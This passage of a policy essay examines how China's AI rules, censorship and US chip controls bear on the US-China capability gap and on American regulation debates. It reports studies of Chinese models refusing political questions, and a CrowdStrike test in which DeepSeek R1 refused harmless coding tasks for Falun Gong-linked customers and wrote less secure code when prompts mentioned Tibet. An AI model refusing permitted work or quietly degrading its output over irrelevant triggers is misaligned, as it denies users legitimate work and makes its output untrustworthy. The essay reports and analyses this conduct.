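CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself, on Nvidia chips in the cloud, so its tests bypassed the second-stage screen that a Chinese company puts between a model and its users. The tests covered hacking, software, science, abstract puzzles and mathematics, where Chinese politics rarely comes up. Raschka counts time only until the weights become public, whether or not anyone in China can yet use the model in an app.

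A Chinese user could thus have a noticeably worse chatbot than an American using the same weights, without any change in the table's figures. The essay's forecast about harmless material being blocked was partly about that chatbot, so testing it requires experiments on censorship itself.

### What censorship does to a model

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3% of the time. These refusals make the Chinese models much less useful on this subject, but the study does not cover coding or mathematics. It also cannot separate the effect of the 2023 rules from that of older censorship, which shaped the Chinese text used to train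 the models.

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether R1 wrote less secure code when prompts included politically sensitive details irrelevant to the task. Its researchers ran the downloaded model themselves, so no outside filter could interfere. Without such details, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. When the customer was connected to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time, often after planning the code in full.

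Those refusals are the clearest case so far of a model rejecting harmless work because of a forbidden association, as Toner, Xiao and Ding predicted. The flawed code is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the party line had taught it to link certain words with bad behaviour in general, but the company did not test that explanation, which would require comparing versions of the same model with and without the political training. R1 still wrote code at its usual standard for customers whose prompts contained nothing sensitive.

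Perplexity, an American search company, came close to making such a pair. *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025) describes how experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then trained R1 further on 40,000 multilingual prompts so that it would answer questions about those topics. The new model answered them freely and did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

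Removing the censorship did not raise those scores, which suggests that the political training had done little to suppress R1's general ability. But Perplexity ran the evaluation itself. It also started from a finished model, so its experiment cannot show whether DeepSeek would have built a better one with different data, or what else DeepSeek's engineers would have done with the time they spent on compliance.

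The three studies are compatible. Censorship makes models much worse on forbidden subjects and somewhat worse on ordinary tasks that mention them, with little detected effect elsewhere. None of the studies quantifies the burden of cleaning the training data, the part of the April draft that had most worried Toner, Xiao and Ding.

### The rules on humanlike AI

That worry returned in December 2025, when the CAC published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality, such as companion chatbots. Providers would have to train on datasets that "conform to the core socialist values" and embody traditional Chinese culture, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The 2023 rules already required outputs to uphold those values, and the draft extended the requirement to training data.

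In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Ding predicted that the duty would be watered down because officials would find it very hard to enforce. He pointed to the softening of the April 2023 draft and to a blacklist of data sources that had disappeared from a later technical standard. He also translated a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, who expected companies to fight another clause that would have required "separate consent" before they trained on users' conversations. Under the existing standard, a company could train on conversations by default as long as users could find the off switch within four clicks. Chen He argued that good training data was already scarce.

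The CAC and four other bodies adopted the final rules on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A summary from GMT8 Press lists transparency, reliability, diversity and security as the aims for training data, but not socialist values. This fits Ding's prediction but does not confirm it, because the summary may omit a phrase that the legal text keeps. Even if the final rules dropped the phrase, companion services that use generative AI still have to meet the older data rules.

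The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and large companies chose to withdraw products by then. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance told users of its Doubao chatbot that it would switch off custom agents on 15 July and that they would lose access to the related data on 15 October. Alibaba's Qwen disabled humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and other agent functions five days later. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over their lost chat histories.

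ByteDance cited only "product adjustments", but the timing leaves little doubt that the rule was the cause. These are the most visible losses any Chinese AI rule has imposed on consumers, and the companies affected have ample legal staff and long experience of the CAC. This weakens the view that flexible enforcement spares big firms. The companies may also have fewer conversations to learn from.

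But the withdrawals did not weaken either company's underlying model. The rules exempt customer service bots and workplace assistants, and the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks they probably do not cover research or internal use. Alibaba could keep training Qwen as before.

### Chips and distillation

American restrictions affect training directly. The United States has long limited sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting Nvidia processors in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring licences. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

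The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the effects on two Chinese labs, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

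Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late. An analyst at Counterpoint Research attributed the wider slowdown to American chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

These delays are longer than any recorded for filing. They also accumulate, because a lab without chips can't train its next model, as it could while waiting for approval. If Moonshot's interval between major releases doubled, its third major release from now would come in three years instead of 18 months.

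The Moonshot figure is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, and the account of Z.ai's delay comes from one person. Chinese companies can also blame Washington more safely than they can blame the CAC. Still, none of these reports lists Chinese AI regulation as a cause, and the American limits explain why a model would be delayed during training, before any regulator sees it.

If blocking distillation can delay a flagship model, its developer was relying on American models to build it. This supports the essay's comparison of Chinese labs to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, which has held up better than the essay's estimate of the lag. The comparison also complicates Sheehan's list of fundamentals, because Chinese labs got some of their new capability in these years from their competitors.

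Beijing has also put limits on compute. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The CAC, which also approves chatbots, was steering labs away from American hardware to build up China's own chip industry. Any resulting delay would come from Chinese policy, but not from the rules on AI content and safety that Americans argue about.

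In October 2026 Beijing also drafted controls on exporting AI technology. The draft came too late to explain the existing gap, but if the final version covers model weights, it could restrict the release of models abroad. Such releases made DeepSeek famous, and the 2023 rules had largely left them alone.

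## What the Chinese case was taken to show about American regulation, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, Americans drew three lessons from China's AI rules, each based on an assumption that its proponents rarely stated. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that the rules slow Chinese labs, so the United States has time to regulate (the head-start argument). The compatibility argument holds that Chinese labs are heavily regulated and compete well anyway, so American labs could do the same. The leniency argument starts from a reading like Zhang's, that China's rules are mild in practice, and concludes that strict American rules would give Chinese labs an advantage.

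| Argument | Unstated assumption | Effect of a smaller capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | The American lead is longer than the time that American rules would cost | Weaker, because there is less lead to spend |
| Compatibility | Chinese labs would not have done much better without the rules, and a leader can carry the same burden as a follower | Stronger as evidence that regulated labs can compete, but any delay now matters more |
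| Leniency | American regulators would be stricter in practice than the CAC | Stronger, because a shorter delay is enough to lose the lead |

The head-start and compatibility arguments can't both be very strong, because the more the rules slow Chinese labs, the less reassuring they are as an example of regulating AI without holding it back.

Another weakness of the compatibility argument is that American labs at the front may not be able to absorb the same paperwork and stay ahead, because they have nobody to copy. A lab that is catching up can copy methods that already work or distil a rival's model.

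The leniency argument depends partly on the year examined. Nepal News' *Trump Is Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025) describes Chinese rules in 2023 as stringent and often ambiguous, and says companies recovered partly by working with the authorities to streamline the rules. If that is right, it supports flexible enforcement in America at least as well as having no rules.

### From prediction to lobbying

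The head-start argument always depended on the circumstances of the time. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, an early newsletter on the subject, said that the United States did not "currently" have to sacrifice effective governance to keep its lead.

Sheehan made the compatibility argument in September 2023. He told Henshall that Chinese companies were heavily regulated but would probably be competitive anyway, which suggested to him that American companies could bear some regulation too. Schneider thought at the time that Chinese chatbots were at about the level of GPT-3, so Sheehan was making a prediction. He made it more than a year before DeepSeek's R1, and it turned out to be right.

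Industry lobbyists, by contrast, cited China to argue against regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their tone when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine. In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Chinese developers already had to test their public chatbots before launch, although for different things.

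Transformer gives this example in its May 2026 history of the race argument, which draws on a then-forthcoming paper by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace the lobbying to 2017, when Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" (artificial general intelligence, or AI of human-level generality) and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese competitors, which operate under different rules.

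By 2025 companies were citing China in support of a wide range of requests. OpenAI's submission on the government's AI Action Plan mentioned the country more than 30 times, in support of requests including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language about competition in the submissions of Anthropic and Google. It also quotes a hearing statement that the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Europe suited this argument better than China did, because Chinese labs were catching up while under regulations of their own.

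David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, made the boldest version of the leniency argument. After R1's release, he said that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe the order's requirements as basic safety reporting. China had required more than that of public chatbots since August 2023.

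The history of the lobbying cannot refute the argument, because a self-serving argument can still be correct. Transformer also discloses an interest of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded Toner's think tank and has close links to Anthropic. But its article also describes how people in and around those organisations used the race with China to argue for controls on chip exports.

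Ó hÉigeartaigh holds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", though he does not go so far as to deny that the two countries compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this passage and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

The race argument was well received in Congress. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that beating China had to come before efforts to regulate (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025). That December President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* objected that he was attacking state rules well before any durable federal ones existed.

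### Ten to one, or 9.8 to one

In late 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much safety rules would shrink the American lead over China in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American advantage in compute of about ten to one, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. He considers the rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. These would require large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if the models could.

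His estimate of the cost goes as follows:

1. Two nonprofits that already do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million for a company that does its own.
2. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth at most.
3. People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested about 1% of training costs in all.
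4. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and location tracking for chips, might add another 1%.

If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys 1/1.02 as much of it, and an advantage of 10 becomes 10/1.02, or about 9.8.

By Alexander's own conversion, a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so a factor of 1.02 is worth log₁₀(1.02), or about 0.9%, of that. The rules would set the United States back three to six days. Alexander also considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. One rule that added 10% to the cost of training would set the country back 15 to 30 days. Ten of them would double the cost of training, cut the advantage to five to one and use up about four to seven months.

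Alexander thinks the chip trade matters far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. Yet Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of China, also worked to loosen the export controls.

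Alexander defends some kinds of AI rules, but not those like Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which puts duties on the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI. His reason is that he thinks China's best chance of winning is in putting AI to use. Safety rules could even help the American side, for instance by making labs protect their models from Chinese spies.

His calculation measures every burden in money, which works well for rules that mainly cost money but less well for rules that make a company wait. A 30-day hold takes 30 days however little the tests cost. That delay would be 4% to 8% of a lead of one to two years, but a third of a three-month lead.

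### Krishnan's reply

The writer Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but not with the conclusion. His reply on Strange Loop Canon, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, first disputes the 1% to 2% figure. Krishnan argues that it holds only if testers can work separately from everyone else, which he says happens in no organisation, because their work slows the people around them. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but which he thinks strains the business far more than its size suggests. He accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to be worth it. He also suspects that more compliance work would put off some of the young researchers labs want to hire.

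Alexander's 1% estimate, based on what people at the labs said, already included staff and delay, and Krishnan does not give a figure of his own. Both positions therefore rest on informal impressions. The Chinese experience partly supports each of them. The filing process took some companies months and a lot of staff time, as Krishnan would expect, but the capability gap still narrowed.

Krishnan also doubts Alexander's description of China as a follower that cares about applications and does not believe in superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder believes in it, as Alexander notes, and the Communist Party can redirect capital very quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. A policy that is safe only while Beijing remains sceptical of superintelligence could become unsafe within a year or two.

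Krishnan grants that some people who warn about China argue in bad faith, especially about chips. But American proposals for AI rules range from bias audits to labels on chatbots, and many are vague. He also thinks rules tend to accumulate, citing finance after 2008 and aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. As for protecting models from spies, he replies that labs already guard them closely and that theft does not seem to drive Chinese progress.

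His last point is that the answer depends on things nobody knows. He lists five:

- how suddenly AI takes off
- how hard it is to align
- how many companies have the best systems
- how much regulation slows them
- how soon China catches up

Each has four settings, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible worlds. He asked Anthropic's model Claude to assign probabilities to them, but he does not claim the results are accurate.

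A simpler decision tree shows where he and Alexander disagree. If AI begins to improve itself and the race is close, every month matters, and rules that slow American labs are a disaster. If progress is gradual and better models decide the outcome, the rules do almost no harm because of a lasting tenfold advantage in compute. If the outcome depends on how widely people use AI, the rules' effect depends on whether they slow adoption.

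The practical disagreement is smaller than it appears. Krishnan thinks that transparency rules, whistleblower protection and testing before release can help, that chip embargoes are probably good, and that most current proposals would not yet do America serious damage. But he rejects a general verdict on "AI safety regulation" as a whole.

### Does the race have a finish line?

The disaster Krishnan described could happen only if there were a point after which the leader could not be caught. Toner doubted that there is one in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She agreed that the United States competes with China on AI, but said a race is different because whoever crosses the line first wins and second place is worthless. AI would be a race in this sense if the first self-improving system kept compounding its advantage. If systems instead improve steadily and spread through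 many uses, being slightly ahead at one moment matters little. One reader of Strange Loop Canon questioned whether even the first self-improving system would secure a win, since a rival that started a few months later could still win if its systems improved faster.

Toner recorded the interview in September 2025, and it came out that November. She said she still stood by the 2023 essay's recommendation, but that its estimate of two to three years was "clearly not right anymore", and she gave a new estimate of six to 12 months. She also said the original estimate had come from "some Chinese investors and folks over there", whereas the essay had credited Chinese AI researchers.

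On Toner's view of the race, the essay's recommendation does not depend on its estimate of the lead. A country in a long competition can bear to lose some of a short lead, but anyone who thinks there is a finish line will want to keep all of it. Toner does not claim to know that there is no finish line, and she called the shape of the competition "pretty unclear".

### The cancelled order

In May 2026 the argument reached Trump. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was so good at hacking that the company limited its release. The White House drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

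On 21 May, Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to begin. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had lobbied him by phone. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration would make it compulsory.

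*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Trump's main reason was that he "just hates regulation", so China may not have been what moved him.

The day before the cancellation, James Pethokoukis defended the race argument in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026) by asking readers to imagine that a Chinese company had launched the first powerful LLM in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Most Americans would have been alarmed. The example shows well why a lead is worth having, but not how much a given rule would shorten it.

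Fortune (2026) reported that Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The order cut the 90 days to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14. It places the 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, while Sheehan places them before public release. The Hoover Institution notes that the order rules out any reading of it as a licensing requirement. The order's opening, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

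The next day Sheehan cited China to argue against the reasoning behind the cancellation. He wrote that China had had the most burdensome AI rules in the world for four years and had largely caught up in that time. He called its vetting of data and models "far more burdensome than anything in either version of Trump's order". He concluded that well-made rules can reduce harm and leave companies free to compete. He did not want the United States to imitate China, and he warned that some proposals would overload companies with paperwork without reducing risk. He wanted government testers and labs to work together more directly, because that was how Chinese regulators had learned to enforce their rules sensibly.

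Sheehan's argument is strong against the claim that any regulation would make the United States lose the AI race. It is a weaker guide to how much a particular American rule would slow American labs, because China's labs were following America's, which are in the lead.

Sacks gave the opposing case on television the following Monday. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, so "every month counts." Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports his warning that an "FDA for AI", an approval process like the one for new drugs, could make the US lose the race. On his figures, a 90-day delay would use up a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day delay a ninth to a sixth. But the scheme was voluntary, and its delays, like those from filing in China, would not add up from one model to the next.

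Trump had refused to risk the American lead, which he was proud of, and Sacks later took the same position, though he thought the lead was small. Unlike the head-start argument, the race argument therefore does not depend on the size of the capability gap.

Within weeks people were using the race argument against the White House. An export restriction forced Anthropic to halt for two weeks before it got limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relayed the worry that such measures would help Chinese companies.

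### Censorship tests and safety tests

When Sheehan says that China's rules are more burdensome, he is comparing different kinds of burden. The Chinese tests check what a chatbot says, and passing them can make the product more evasive. The safety tests in SB 53 or Trump's order check what a model can do, such as break into computer systems, and don't affect the product unless they find something alarming. They also require specialists and compute, while the Chinese tests mostly require a long list of questions. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the burden of American safety testing from the burden of Chinese censorship.

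The wait for approval is more comparable. American officials who test AI models for hacking skills could create the same kind of queue that at first delayed some Chinese launches by months. If Sheehan is right that the Chinese process improved as regulators gained experience, a fixed deadline and skilled staff matter more than the length of the rules.

Some Americans objected to China's approach to AI regulation for reasons that did not depend on whether it slowed Chinese labs. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes a warning against "adopting the Chinese model approach" on the ground that state-driven rules harm the public.

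Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to keep a lead over China and also wants AI development to slow down. In 2025 he told Axios that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Amodei's two positions are consistent if export controls lengthen the American lead and a slowdown uses up only part of it. This is the head-start argument with export controls, rather than Chinese regulation, holding China's labs back.

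In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). His charge, that companies are shaping rules to suit themselves, does not depend on China.

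His remark in June that every month counts is a more direct challenge to the waiting period. Three waits of 60 to 90 days add up to six to nine months, the entire lead he described. The lead would shrink by that much only if American labs made no progress during the waits and Chinese labs did not depend on American models for their own progress. We cannot learn from the Chinese record how much a wait like this would slow a lab, because the Interim Measures let a lab use a new model to develop the next one as soon as the new model is trained.
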